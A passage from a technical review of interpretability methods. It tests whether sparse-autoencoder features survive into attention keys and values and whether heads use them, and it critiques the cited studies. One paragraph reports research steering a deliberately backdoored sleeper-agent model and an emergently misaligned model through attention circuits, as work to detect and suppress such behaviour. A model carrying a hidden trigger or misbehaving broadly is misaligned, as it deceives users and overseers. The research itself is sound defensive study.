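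These cosine similarities make the reconstructions look better than they are. The square of the cosine is the share of a vector's squared length that lies along its reconstruction, so 0.84 corresponds to about 71% and 0.658 to about 43%. Part of the gap may also come from the choice of coordinates, since invertible changes to W_V that leave the model's behaviour the same can alter how sparse the values look. *LowRAM* (2026), a study of cache compression, found that reconstruction error correlates only weakly with task performance, and that the different scales of keys and values make their errors hard to compare.

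Ma and colleagues also report that the models predicted text slightly better with eight features per vector than in the baseline. For Yi-6B, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 5.245 to 5.149. They take this as a sign that the remaining features are noise. But they list results for only one layer per model, and they call the baseline both "dense" and a "full-rank reconstruction", so it may not have used the original keys. If it was a reconstruction with 128 features, from SAEs trained to use 32, the extra features could have made its predictions worse than those from the original keys.

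Ma and colleagues' interpretations of individual features are even weaker, because they rest on ten short test texts. The paper presents layer 30 as separating the two meanings of "bank", yet the strongest features it lists are active on other words, such as "water" and "money". It labels one of these, feature 1556, "Location / Nature" for "river" and "Action / Movement" for "went". The experiments do support the claims that a few features can approximate keys fairly well and that values in deep layers need more. Ma and colleagues did not match their features to the stream's, so we don't know which stream features the dictionaries contain.

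A missing match is weak evidence that a feature is gone. An SAE is trained to minimise reconstruction error, so it tends to miss a feature that makes up little of the key, even if a probe could read that feature easily. The new dictionary may also split one stream feature into several or merge several into one. The SAE also has to be trained on individual tokens' keys or values. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found interpretable features in attention layer outputs, but by then each head has averaged its values over many tokens, so their dictionaries cannot show what one token's value contains.

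Two variants are especially useful for keys. *S³-Attention* (2026) trains one SAE on keys and reuses it on queries, so that both are described with the same features, though a dictionary trained on keys may describe queries poorly. For a property that a researcher can control, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) needs no dictionary. It takes the difference between the average q kᵀ over token pairs that match on the property and the average over pairs that don't, with other properties held fixed. The rank of this difference is the number of dimensions in which the head's queries and keys interact through that property. The method misses anything in a key that doesn't interact with the head's queries.

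### The distinguishability test

Linear probes miss non-linear readouts, and any probe can fail because of poor training. Murphy avoids both problems by measuring how much two probability distributions overlap before and after a projection. This requires noise, because in an ordinary transformer an input produces one exact vector at each point, and an ideal observer could tell any two different vectors apart, however close they were. Adding noise makes each input produce a distribution of vectors, which can overlap with the distribution from another input.

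Murphy adds the noise inside LayerNorm, in every place where the model reads the stream. GPT-2 small has 25 of these: two in each of its 12 layers and one before the output. Write norm(x) for LayerNorm without its learned scale and shift. The noisy version is

z = norm(x)

v = norm(z + η), with η drawn from N(0, σ² I)

n = γ ⊙ v + β

Each of the 25 reads has its own noise level σ. Murphy limits the total information that all the reads can pass on, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and training determines how this total is divided among them. Reads that matter more for the model's predictions can therefore have less noise.

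The noise would damage an unprepared model, so Murphy first fine-tunes all the weights on about 2 billion tokens to match the original model's predictions. Performance stays close to the original when the limit is above roughly 10,000 nats, and the main results on attention heads use a limit of 15,000. These results are for the fine-tuned model, which is only a stand-in for GPT-2 small, and Murphy leaves open when conclusions about it also hold for the original.

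The overlap between two clouds p_1 and p_2 is the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

BC = ∫ √(p_1(v) p_2(v)) dv

It is 1 if the clouds are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all. The Bhattacharyya distance, −log BC, grows as they separate. For two Gaussian clouds with noise σ in every direction and centres a distance δ apart,

−log BC = δ² / (8σ²)

If δ = 4σ, the Bhattacharyya distance is 2 and the coefficient is 0.14. An ideal observer who sees one vector, equally likely to come from either cloud, guesses the right cloud 98% of the time. If a key projection keeps 10% of the squared distance between the centres, the Bhattacharyya distance falls to 0.2, the coefficient rises to 0.82, and the observer is right 74% of the time.

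For a query, key or value matrix A, the data-processing inequality means that

BC after A ≥ BC before A

so the share of the Bhattacharyya distance that survives lies between 0 and 1. As with retained norm, only the row space of the merged matrix matters, so invertible changes to the keys have no effect. In the Gaussian case, the surviving share is simply the squared retained norm of the difference between the two centres. Murphy's clouds lie on a sphere, so this is only an approximation, and Murphy estimates their overlap after projection by random sampling.

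To apply the test to language, Murphy made 80 pairs of texts by replacing one noun in each text with a random noun of the same category. Murphy left out pairs with very large effects because they made the whole model's states easy to tell apart and hid the differences between heads. The keys of most heads in layers 2 to 10 kept about 0.1 of the distance, roughly as much as random projections do. The keys of seven heads kept clearly more, and earlier studies had linked six of these heads to induction.

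This pattern makes sense because an induction head has to find positions that follow a given token, so its key just after the changed noun must depend on that noun. Farrell's "I follow X" features carry this kind of information. In layer 5, the advantage faded with distance from the changed noun. In six of the seven heads, only the keys showed the advantage, and the queries and values stayed near the random baseline. Head 7 in layer 4 was the exception, keeping an unusually large share in its keys, queries and values. This head and head 8 in layer 5 scored almost zero on the usual test for induction, which measures only where a head attends and so missed the sensitivity in their keys.

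The test measures differences between pairs of texts, and changing a noun can alter many features at once, so it doesn't isolate a single feature. If we instead compare each state with a copy from which we have removed the feature, the difference points along d_i, and the surviving share is roughly the squared retained norm again. But this comparison holds everything else in the stream fixed, so it ignores confusion with other features, which is the main obstacle to readability. A better version would compare the mixture of all clouds for tokens with the feature against the mixture for tokens without it. This would include the background, but the overlap of large mixtures is difficult to compute.

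A smaller bias arises because Murphy gives both texts in a pair the same noise in earlier layers. This reduces random variation but yields a lower bound on the overlap, which can make the texts look easier to distinguish than they are. The test is therefore most reliable for showing that a feature cannot be read. If two clouds overlap almost completely in a head's keys, no readout of those keys can separate them in the noisy model.

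### What predicting heads from other heads implies

A feature that is readable in one head's keys may be readable in many others. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* predicted the keys of each head in Llama 3.1 8B from those of five other heads, using a linear map. On web text, the predictions explained 76% of the variance on average. The researchers then ran the model with half of its key heads, half of its value heads, or half of each replaced by such predictions:

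| Replaced by predictions | GSM8K | Average of six maths tests | Fall in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.35% | 36.77% | – |
| Half of the key heads | 74.60% | 34.80% | 1.97 points |
| Half of the value heads | 72.78% | 32.47% | 4.30 points |
| Half of both | 71.03% | 30.04% | 6.73 points |

One table in the paper labels the six-test averages as GSM8K results, but GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, is only one of the six tests, according to the appendix. The averages also hide large differences. On the algebra test, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 37.2% with predicted keys and to 30.4% with predicted values.

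If one head's keys were an exact linear function of other heads' keys, any linear probe on the first head could be rewritten as a probe on the others. The high predictability of keys therefore suggests that heads share many readable features, but it doesn't establish whether a particular feature is among them. A feature that accounts for 1% of a key's variance could lie entirely within the 24% of variance that the predictions miss, and a stream feature that is absent from every head's keys would not affect the predictions.

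An error in a value directly changes the head's output, while an error in a key matters only if it changes the attention weights, so the larger losses for values also don't show that values contain more features. But separate evidence suggests that values are less redundant. In the model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines, different heads' OV circuits read subspaces that are about as similar as random ones, or slightly less similar.

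No published study seems to have measured the share of the stream's features that can be read from keys, or the share that can be read from values. Liu and Deng come closest, projecting SAE features into the next layer's queries and keys and simulating the attention from each feature to every other. Their method relies on weights, so it doesn't show whether a feature can be distinguished from everything else in a real key, and this part of their analysis doesn't cover values.

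### A protocol

The following steps would produce that missing measurement for one layer of a model, using the less demanding tests to decide where the others are worth running.

1. Choose a layer and an SAE trained on the stream at the point where that layer's attention heads read it. Run the model on about 2 million tokens from many documents, and save the stream, the SAE's activations, the keys before rotation and the values. Set aside a fifth of the documents for testing.
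2. Merge the fixed parts of the normalisation into W_K and W_V. Recompute some keys and values from the stream and confirm that they match the saved ones.
3. Compute the retained norm of every live feature's decoder direction in each head's keys and values. Rank it against the whole dictionary and against 1,000 covariance-matched directions.
4. Select a few hundred features at random for the main measurement. Add some that rank very high or very low, and analyse these separately to see how often the weight test misleads.
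5. For each selected feature, train linear probes on the stream, on each head's keys, on each head's values, and on several random projections of the stream with the same number of dimensions as a key. Use the same tokens and training settings throughout, and report the AUC on the test documents.
6. Repeat the training with shuffled labels. If the AUC on the test documents is clearly above 0.5, look for a leak between the training and test sets before going on.
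7. Calculate how much of each probe's signal comes directly from the feature, using z_i uᵀ W d_i / r. Find the feature that correlates most strongly with it, and retest the probe on equal numbers of tokens with both, neither and only one of the two.
8. Call the feature readable in a head's keys or values if the probe beats the random projections, at least half of its signal comes directly from the feature, and it stays above chance on the balanced tokens. The threshold of one half is a convention, so fix it before looking at the results.
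9. Train SAEs on the keys and values of the heads with the most readable features, and check whether the matches agree with the probes. Where they disagree, inspect the tokens on which the two differ.
10. If a claim that a feature is unreadable has to cover non-linear readouts, try a small non-linear probe with the same controls. Use the distinguishability test if there is enough computing power to fine-tune the model, and report how closely the fine-tuned model matches the original.
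11. For the randomly selected features, report the share that is readable in keys only, in values only, in both and in neither, for each head and for the layer as a whole.

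## Does attention use a feature that survives?

A feature that can be read from a head's keys or values may still have no effect on the head. Keys affect the head only through their dot products with its queries, and values affect its output only at positions it attends to. A feature counts as used only if removing it from the keys or values changes where the head attends or what it writes.

On the key side, some query has to have a component along W_K d_j, the feature's image in the key. The feature also has to change some positions' scores more than others, because adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Finally, the position has to be in real competition for attention. Suppose that removing the feature lowers one position's score by 2 and leaves the other scores alone. The position's attention weight A then becomes

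A′ = A e⁻² / (1 − A + A e⁻²)

The same change to the key lowers an attention weight of 0.5 to 0.12, one of 0.999 to 0.993, and one of 0.001 to about 0.0001. Only the first of these drops changes the head's output much.

On the value side, feature j at token s adds the following to the head's output at token t:

A_ts (z_j / r_s) W_O W_V d_j

A value adds almost nothing to the residual stream when its attention weight A_ts is close to zero. A head's output matrix W_O has more rows than columns and usually has no null space, so it may shrink a feature but rarely removes it. A feature that is readable in an attended value therefore usually reaches the stream, though a later component still has to read it there.

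### The score between two features

Putting the SAE's description of the stream into both the query and the key splits an attention score into pairs of features. If W_Q and W_K are the merged matrices, then

S_ts = Σ_i Σ_j [z_i(t) z_j(s) / (r_t r_s)] s_ij + remaining terms

s_ij = (W_Q d_i) · (W_K d_j) / √d_head = d_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_j / √d_head

s_ij is the score between feature i as query and feature j as key. It is bilinear, meaning linear in each direction separately, so doubling the strength of either feature doubles the pair's contribution to the attention score. For example, if s_ij is 8, the features have strengths 6 and 5, and both normalisation factors are 10, the pair adds 2.4 to the attention score. This multiplies the position's weight by 11 before the softmax rescales the weights to add up to 1.

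The remaining terms involve the SAE's errors and constants such as biases. A query feature paired with a constant in the key adds nearly the same amount to the score at every position, so the softmax cancels it. A key feature paired with a constant in the query does affect attention, even without a matching query feature, because it raises or lowers its position's score for every query. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found such terms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. In some heads, the query's bias interacted with key features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names regardless of the query.

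In models with rotary embedding, the score also depends on the distance between the two tokens:

s_ij(t, s) = (W_Q d_i)ᵀ R_(s−t) (W_K d_j) / √d_head

If both images point the same way within a pair of entries that rotates by one radian per token, the score is proportional to the cosine of the distance in tokens. The cosine is 1 at distance zero, 0.54 at one token and −0.99 at three, so the same two features raise the score at some distances and lower it at others. Only pairs of features whose images lie in the slowly rotating entries have roughly the same score at all distances.

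### Key hubs

Liu and Deng used these scores to look for features that attract attention, without running the model on any text. They computed s_ij for every pair of features in an SAE's dictionary and every head in the next layer. For each query feature, they then applied a softmax over the key features, as if every feature in the dictionary appeared once in a text. The result, a_ij, is the share of query feature i's attention that would go to key feature j.

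A feature is called a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten largest shares of attention it receives average more than 0.25. It is called a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 0.95 of its attention goes to ten keys. On average, 2.90% of a layer's features were key hubs in Gemma-2-2B, 6.15% in Gemma-2-9B and 0.85% in Llama-3.1-8B. Query specialists were much more common, at 39.5%, 53.8% and 9.8% respectively.

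The number of hubs depends heavily on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.25 to 0.05 raises the shares to 14.2%, 27.3% and 3.6%. Liu and Deng suggest that Llama has fewer hubs partly because its dictionary has 32,768 features, compared with 16,384 for Gemma-2-9B, so each key faces more competition. The larger denominator can't fully explain Llama's lower percentage, since the percentages correspond to about 1,000 hubs per layer in Gemma-2-9B and only 280 in Llama.

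To check the predictions, Liu and Deng removed features from the stream on real text. They tested up to 100 hubs per layer, each on the text that activates it most strongly. For each hub, they measured how much the average attention from later tokens changed in the head where the hub scored highest. For query specialists, they measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the token's attention weights before and after removal, which is zero if nothing changes. They paired each feature with a control that was active on the same token, had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, and met neither criterion in any head. The table gives medians for selected layers.

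| Model | Layer | Change in attention to hub (percentage points) | Same for control | KL for query specialist | Same for control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | 0.17 | 0.010 | 0.246 | 0.00008 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 0.25 | 0.006 | 0.056 | 0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 0.20 | 0.023 | 0.040 | 0.00029 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.024 | 0.00006 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 0.028 | 0.00005 |
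| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 0.011 | 0.0009 | 0.012 | 0.00017 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 0.24 | 0.018 | 0.045 | 0.00058 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 | 0.27 | 0.020 | 0.059 | 0.00066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26 | 0.29 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.00052 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 0.11 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.00023 |

Across the layers tested, removing a hub had a larger effect than removing its control in 88–98% of pairs, and the median ratio of the hub's effect to the control's ranged from 9 to 37. For query specialists, the ranges were 93–100% and 43 to 2,161. Llama's early layers had too few hubs to test.

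The changes for hubs look tiny because each is an average over many later tokens, typically 50 to 80. An average change of 0.25 percentage points across 60 tokens adds up to 15 points, so it could come from a single token moving 15% of its attention. The table gives the size of each change but not its direction, so it doesn't show whether attention to the hub fell, as the theory predicts it should.

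The controls also have a weakness. The experiment removes z_j d_j, but Liu and Deng matched only the length of d_j, not the activation z_j. They tested each hub where it is most active but required only that the control be active, so the vector removed for the hub was probably longer. This difference may explain some of the ratio of 9 to 37. Matching the length of z_j d_j would show how much.

The simulation makes stronger assumptions than the ablations. It makes every feature compete with every other, including features that never occur in the same text, whereas Liu and Deng estimate that only a few hundred features compete in a real context. It also normalises each decoder direction separately, which gives each feature the strength of an entire stream vector. If two features each account for a fifth of the stream's length at their tokens, their real contribution to the score is a twenty-fifth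 of the simulated one. A simulated score of 10, large enough to dominate almost any softmax, then becomes 0.4, which raises a position's weight by only about half. The simulated scores also leave out rotary embedding, so they ignore the distance between tokens.

Liu and Deng only examined the layer directly after the SAE, and a feature may matter more in later layers. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that strengthening a layer 24 feature in Gemma-2-9B raised most heads' attention to the correct answer in a later layer that the paper identifies as important, but clearly lowered the attention of more heads in the layer right after the feature. The same paper shows why correlation is poor evidence of use. One feature had high mutual information, a measure of statistical association, but strengthening it had little effect and raised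 attention to the answer less.

### Finding the pairs that matter on real text

The method Kamath and colleagues call QK attribution calculates each feature pair's contribution to the attention score for one token pair, using the features' actual strengths, and sorts the contributions by size. This removes the assumption that all features occur together, but a large contribution may still not change the attention. Adding 2 points to a position's score makes little difference if the position already has almost all the attention, and may not be enough if it has almost none. Kamath and colleagues point out that explaining why a head attends to one position can also require explaining why it doesn't attend to others, and they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory pairs responsible.

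An alternative is to learn which pairs can be left out without changing the attention weights. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* lists an early method of this kind by Wynrow and Sharkey (2024), which learns a sparse mask over pairs of query and key features. It has three steps:

1. Train one dictionary to predict a layer's queries from the normalised stream and another to predict its keys. The main aim of training is to reproduce the attention weights, not every detail of the queries and keys, because many details affect only scores that the softmax turns into almost zero.
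2. Multiply the two dictionaries' decoder directions together. This gives a table M with one entry for each query feature, key feature and head, which plays the role of s_ij.
3. Give every entry a mask value m_ij that starts at 1, and compute the scores as Σ_i Σ_j z_i m_ij M_ij z_j. Train the mask to keep the attention weights close to the originals, with a penalty that pushes mask values towards zero.

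The mask keeps a pair only if removing it would change the attention weights by enough to outweigh the reduction in the penalty. This improves on sorting pairs by their weights, because the mask can discard a pair with a large M_ij if its features never occur together or if it only raises scores that stay too low to noticeably affect attention.

With 2,400 features in each dictionary, a layer of GPT-2 small has about 69 million pairs of query and key features across its twelve heads. In the three layers tested, only 25,000 to 51,000 pairs remained after masking, and the attention weights were still close to the originals. This suggests that most overlaps between query and key features are interference that the layer doesn't use. But 80–95% of the dictionary features never activated after training, which may mean that the training worked poorly. The penalty also applies to average text, so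 it may remove a pair that matters a great deal in one rare context.

Another approach starts from the head's own weights. The singular value decomposition of W_QK gives up to d_head pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, and the attention score is a sum over these pairs. In a toy model studied in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026), the effect of a single pair of features was initially spread over several singular pairs. Later in training, only one singular pair contributed significantly, and its contribution grew with the strength of the features. If this happens in language models, we could identify what a head matches from its singular pairs, without an SAE. However, in most models a head has only 64 or 128 pairs, so a head that matches more features than this can't have a separate pair for each.

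### Changing a feature only where queries and keys read it

Removing a feature from the residual stream affects queries, keys, values and the next MLP. A more specific test subtracts the feature's contribution from a head's keys alone, recomputes the softmax and compares the attention weights before and after. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) runs the equivalent test on queries, in its own trained replacement for attention layers. It removes a feature from the input to the query, leaves the keys unchanged, and measures the KL divergence between the old and new attention weights. It reports the largest divergence over 1 million tokens. A maximum can reveal a rare use, but it may come from one exceptional token. The share of the feature's active tokens with a large divergence would better measure its normal role.

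Kamath and colleagues applied this approach to the model's behaviour. In one of their texts, the narrator loved visiting Aunt Sally. The text ends with a second "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". They selected the heads that carried most of the information from "Sally" to the final token, roughly 3–10% of all heads. Then they changed the strength of features for "name of an aunt or uncle" on the word "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. When they removed the features, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of copying "Sally". The heads' values still contained the information about "Sally", so the failure came from the change in where the heads attended.

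The same method worked on two other tasks. When the model had to give the opposite of "petit" in French, weakening features for "opposite" in the queries made it predict synonyms of "small". On a multiple-choice question, Kamath and colleagues changed the answer by weakening features for "correct answer" in the keys of the right option and adding them to the keys of a wrong one. These results are strong evidence that attention uses the features, because the researchers changed them only inside the QK circuit and saw a specific change in behaviour. But the results come from a handful of chosen texts, so they can't show how common such features are.

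They had to change many heads at once, and they suspect that later heads compensate when an earlier one stops attending. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many. So a head may use a feature even if removing the feature from that head doesn't change the model's answer, which is a reason to measure the head's attention as well as the model's output.

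In *Feature-Resolved Attention*, Manning-Coe, Aljaafari and colleagues also split attention into contributions from features and used this to steer models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. The first was a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears, built on TinyStories-33M, a very small language model. Steering suppressed the hidden behaviour in every case and recovered the original text word for word in 20% of cases. The second showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. Intervening in its QK circuit gave close to 40% more control over the misbehaviour than conventional steering.

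Manning-Coe and colleagues call the second result surprising because earlier interventions on attention had concentrated on the OV circuit. The result suggests that where a head attends can matter at least as much for this kind of behaviour as what it copies. Steering can push a feature to strengths that never occur naturally, so the result shows that the feature can control attention, but not that the model normally relies on it. The 40% gain also combines the effects of two differences from conventional steering, a finer choice of features and a different place to intervene. Steering the same features at matched strength through the values would separate these effects.

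### Direct feature attribution for values

Values are simpler than keys because there is no softmax after them. Kissane and colleagues introduced direct feature attribution (DFA), which holds the attention weights and normalisation factors at their actual values so that a head's output is linear in the stream's features. Their SAEs describe the attention-weighted averages of values from all of a layer's heads, joined into one long vector. The encoder direction of an output feature i therefore splits into one piece e_i,h for each head h, and the feature's value before the non-linearity is

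f_i = Σ_h Σ_s A^h_ts (e_i,h · v^h_s) + bias

Each term belongs to one head and one source token. Putting a stream SAE's features into the value v^h_s divides the terms further, and source feature j at token s contributes

c_ij = Σ_h A^h_ts [z_j(s) / r_s] (e_i,h · W_V^h d_j)

These contributions, plus those of the biases and the stream SAE's error, add up exactly to f_i. For example, one of Kissane and colleagues' features predicts that "board" comes next because "board" followed the current token earlier in the text. DFA can show how much of such a feature's activation comes from the earlier "board" and through which heads.

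The division is exact only for the output feature, which approximately describes what the heads produced. In GPT-2 small, replacing the heads' output with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 76% to 99% of the prediction quality lost by deleting that output, depending on the layer. DFA can't trace the part of the output that the reconstruction misses back to its source.

Kamath and colleagues calculate a similar quantity, called a head loading, for features in the streams of adjacent layers. They use the target feature's decoder direction instead of its encoder direction and multiply by the activations of both features. A head loading therefore measures how much the head writes along the direction that the target feature adds to the stream, whereas DFA measures how much the head changes the target's activation. The two measures can rank heads differently when the encoder and decoder directions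 differ.

DFA can be applied recursively. With the attention weights and LayerNorm frozen, each component that wrote to a source token's residual stream also contributes linearly to the output feature. Some of these components are earlier attention layers, whose outputs Kissane and colleagues can again divide into SAE features and trace to still earlier tokens. The recursion stops at MLP layers because their neurons are non-linear. DFA can identify an MLP's output as a source, but it cannot divide that output among its causes. In a model that alternates attention and MLP layers, many paths therefore cannot be traced all the way back.

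### What frozen attention hides

A feature often affects both where a head attends and what it copies, but DFA measures only the second effect. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, a and b, whose attention scores would be equal without feature j. Feature j is active on a, where it adds 2 to the score and 2 to the value along the direction that the output feature reads. Token b has a value of 5 along that direction.

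| | Attention to a | Attention to b | Output feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feature j | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × 5 = 2.36 |
| Without it, attention frozen | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 × 0 + 0.12 × 5 = 0.60 |
| Without it, attention recomputed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0 + 0.50 × 5 = 2.50 |

DFA attributes 1.76 of the output feature's 2.36, about three-quarters, to feature j. This is a correct account of what the head copied, but it would be a wrong prediction of what happens without the feature. Removing feature j makes the output slightly larger, because the head's attention shifts to b.

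Kamath and colleagues found that this omission made their earlier circuit diagrams useless for many texts. The diagram for the text about Aunt Sally had a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", which showed only that the head attended to the right word. Removing the feature from the values alone, from the keys alone and from both separates its effect through the values from its effect through the keys. The attention weights need recomputing only when the keys change.

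### Whether later layers read what a head writes

A value feature that reaches the stream still needs a reader. The logit lens is a common shortcut that multiplies a feature's decoder direction directly by the output matrix U, to see which tokens the feature promotes. It leaves out everything that later layers do with the feature. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, add these indirect effects with derivatives:

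logit lens: Uᵀ d_i

Query Lens: Uᵀ [Π_k (I + J_k)] d_i

Here J_k is the Jacobian of component k, which gives the change in the component's output for a small change in its input. The product runs over all later attention and MLP layers in order. The identity matrix I carries the feature past a component unchanged.

To test the lens, Lee and colleagues steered each feature and recorded the 25 tokens whose ranks rose most. In GPT-2 small, the lens's top 25 tokens included 15.2% of these tokens, compared with 12.6% for the logit lens. The figures were 10.6% and 6.1% in Gemma-3-270M, 9.3% and 7.8% in Gemma-3-1B, and 9.4% and 8.3% in Qwen-3-1.7B, though the confidence intervals overlap in the last two models. The improvement is evidence that later layers read many features and pass on a changed version. But the lens still misses about 85% or more of the promoted tokens. One likely reason is that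 the lens is based on a derivative, which describes small changes, while strong steering changes which position gets the most weight in a softmax or which neurons are active.

Lee and colleagues also propose the Subspace Channel Hypothesis, that each later layer reads features only through its own low-dimensional subspace, or channel. They tested it in GPT-2 small with 1,000 features from each layer. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, they computed the later layer's response to every feature, J_k d_i, and fitted a rank-64 linear map from features to responses. Then they measured how much the maps' subspaces overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces would overlap by about 64/768, or 0.08.

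Maps to the same later layer overlapped much more than maps to different later layers. Among maps from the same earlier layer, the overlap fell as the later layers got farther apart. Lee and colleagues conclude that each layer reads through its own channel.

The test compares the wrong subspaces for this conclusion. Each map has the form W = BA, where A picks out what the layer reads from the feature and B determines the direction of its response. Lee and colleagues compared column spaces, which depend on B. A layer that reads every direction in the stream but always writes into the same narrow subspace would produce the same result. Comparing the row spaces, which depend on A, would test the hypothesis directly. The maps' low rank isn't evidence either, because the method imposed it.

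The hypothesis may still be right in a weaker form. The twelve heads of a GPT-2 small layer can together read nearly the whole residual stream, so a channel would have to be a set of directions that the layer amplifies, while other directions reach it more weakly. Even then, the responses combine attention and MLP, so a channel for the whole layer would not show whether a feature reaches the keys and values.

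### When the head uses a combination of features

All of these methods test whether individual SAE features survive, but a head may rely on a relation between features. After reading that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in London, a model has to represent who lives where, as well as the four names. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey by Wattenberg and Viegas, warns that feature-based methods might miss such information, which it calls dark matter. It also describes "echo" features, which are several vectors for the same concept that may have different effects on the output. A head might use one of these vectors and ignore another.

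*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* gives a concrete case in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The model reads several facts, each made of an entity, a relation and a second entity, and then has to supply the second entity for a given entity and relation. In the first layer, one head writes an address for each fact, and another writes the answer. The address is almost exactly a sum:

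address(E, R) ≈ μ + u_E + v_R

where μ is a shared average, u_E depends on the entity and v_R on the relation. This sum accounts for 99.8% of the variance between addresses. The second layer's queries contain the entity and relation from the question, and its heads attend to the fact whose key matches both. A fact about the right entity but the wrong relation matches only in part, so neither component alone is enough to select the answer.

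*Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of the project, describes the causal test. Copying the correct address onto a different fact made the model about equally likely to give either answer. When the researchers also corrupted the original address, the right answer's score went from an average of 24.5 above the other's to 24.5 below it. The second layer therefore uses the address, and a linear probe on the stream identifies it with 100% accuracy.

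An SAE trained on the same vectors did not have a clean feature for each address. The best feature for each of the 1,000 addresses had an average F1 score of 0.195. F1 combines how often a feature is right when it is active with how many of the relevant cases it catches. An ideal dictionary could score just as low. Each address is the sum of an entity part and a relation part, so a dictionary with separate features for entities and relations would describe it correctly. If the model has 100 entities and ten relations, which would give 1,000 addresses, a perfect feature for an entity is active for all ten of that entity's addresses, and its F1 score for any one of them is 0.18.

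The scores for the separate parts are therefore better evidence of a problem. At the output of the head that writes the address, the best features averaged 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations, although probes identified both perfectly. The SAE reconstructed the vectors almost exactly, and the model still solved the task with the reconstructions, so the SAE had kept the information but spread it over several features. Testing those features one at a time could make each look unimportant to attention even if the head depended on their sum.

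The toy model doesn't show how often this happens in language models, and not every relation is lost in this way. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* studied a toy model that represents the order of two tokens through the relative strength of their features. It found SAE features whose activation values tracked the order, so a researcher who recorded only whether each feature was active would miss this information. A safer way to test whether attention uses a relation is to find the subspace that a probe needs to identify the whole combination, remove it from the keys, and compare the effect with that of removing each SAE feature separately.

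## Which feed-forward neurons write a given feature?

A feature can reach a head's keys and values only if an earlier component wrote it to the residual stream. That component may not be an MLP, so it makes sense to check which layers' MLPs contributed before examining thousands of neurons.

### Finding the layer

To measure what one MLP does to a feature, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, encode the stream after the layer twice with the same SAE, once intact and once with the MLP's output m subtracted:

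Δz_i = z_i(x_next) − z_i(x_next − m)

Subtracting m leaves the stream as it was just before the MLP. If Δz_i is zero, the MLP did not change the feature's activation. If Δz_i equals the whole activation, the feature would be inactive without this MLP's output.

The stream carries features forward, so the MLP that wrote a feature may be many layers back. The same subtraction works for any earlier MLP, but the differences don't always add up to the feature's activation. Suppose a feature needs a score above 2 to turn on, and two MLPs supply 1.5 each, for an activation of 3. Removing either MLP lowers the score to 1.5 and turns the feature off, so each has a difference of 3, and the differences add up to 6. The dot products of the encoder direction with each MLP's output, here 1.5 and 1.5, do add up to 3, so they are a better way to divide the credit.

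Both measures require running the model on text. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) proposed a shortcut that uses only the SAEs' weights. It compares a feature's decoder direction after a layer with the most similar decoder direction in each of three other dictionaries: those for the stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the feature probably existed already. If only the MLP output has one, the MLP probably created the feature. Close matches in both suggest that the MLP processed an existing feature.

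In Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues found that these similarities correlated with which features were active together. Removing the closest match also turned off the target feature more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. But in the largest group of active features, which they labelled "From nowhere", none of the matched features was active. The apparent source also changed with the context. Of the features that seemed to come from the MLP alone on some token, 82% had no active match on another token. A method that uses only weights gives the same answer for every token, so it cannot describe this variation.

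Droste and colleagues measured how much the shortcut misses. They trained SAEs on the stream before layer 8 of Pythia-160M, on that layer's MLP output and on the stream after it. They collected triples from 20 million tokens, each made of an earlier stream feature, an MLP-output feature and a target feature that the first two seemed to predict together. They then removed the MLP-output feature from the stream and re-encoded it. They counted an effect as strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. The shortcut missed a triple if neither of the other two features had a decoder cosine with the target above a threshold.

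| | Pythia-160M | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Triples tested by removal | 262,735 | 30,000 |
| Triples with a strong effect | 38,125 | 12,139 |
| Strong effects missed at a cosine threshold of 0.7 | 88.0% | 53.6% |
| Strong effects missed at a cosine threshold of 0.4 | 62.1% | 18.9% |

The Gemma figures cover only the highest-ranked candidates, so they don't show what the shortcut would miss across all of that model's triples. A high cosine was still informative in Pythia, where 70.2% of triples with a cosine of at least 0.7 between the MLP-output feature and the target had a strong effect, compared with 14.5% of all triples. Laptev and colleagues' shortcut therefore finds some real sources but misses most, and a low cosine is very weak evidence that a feature isn't a source.

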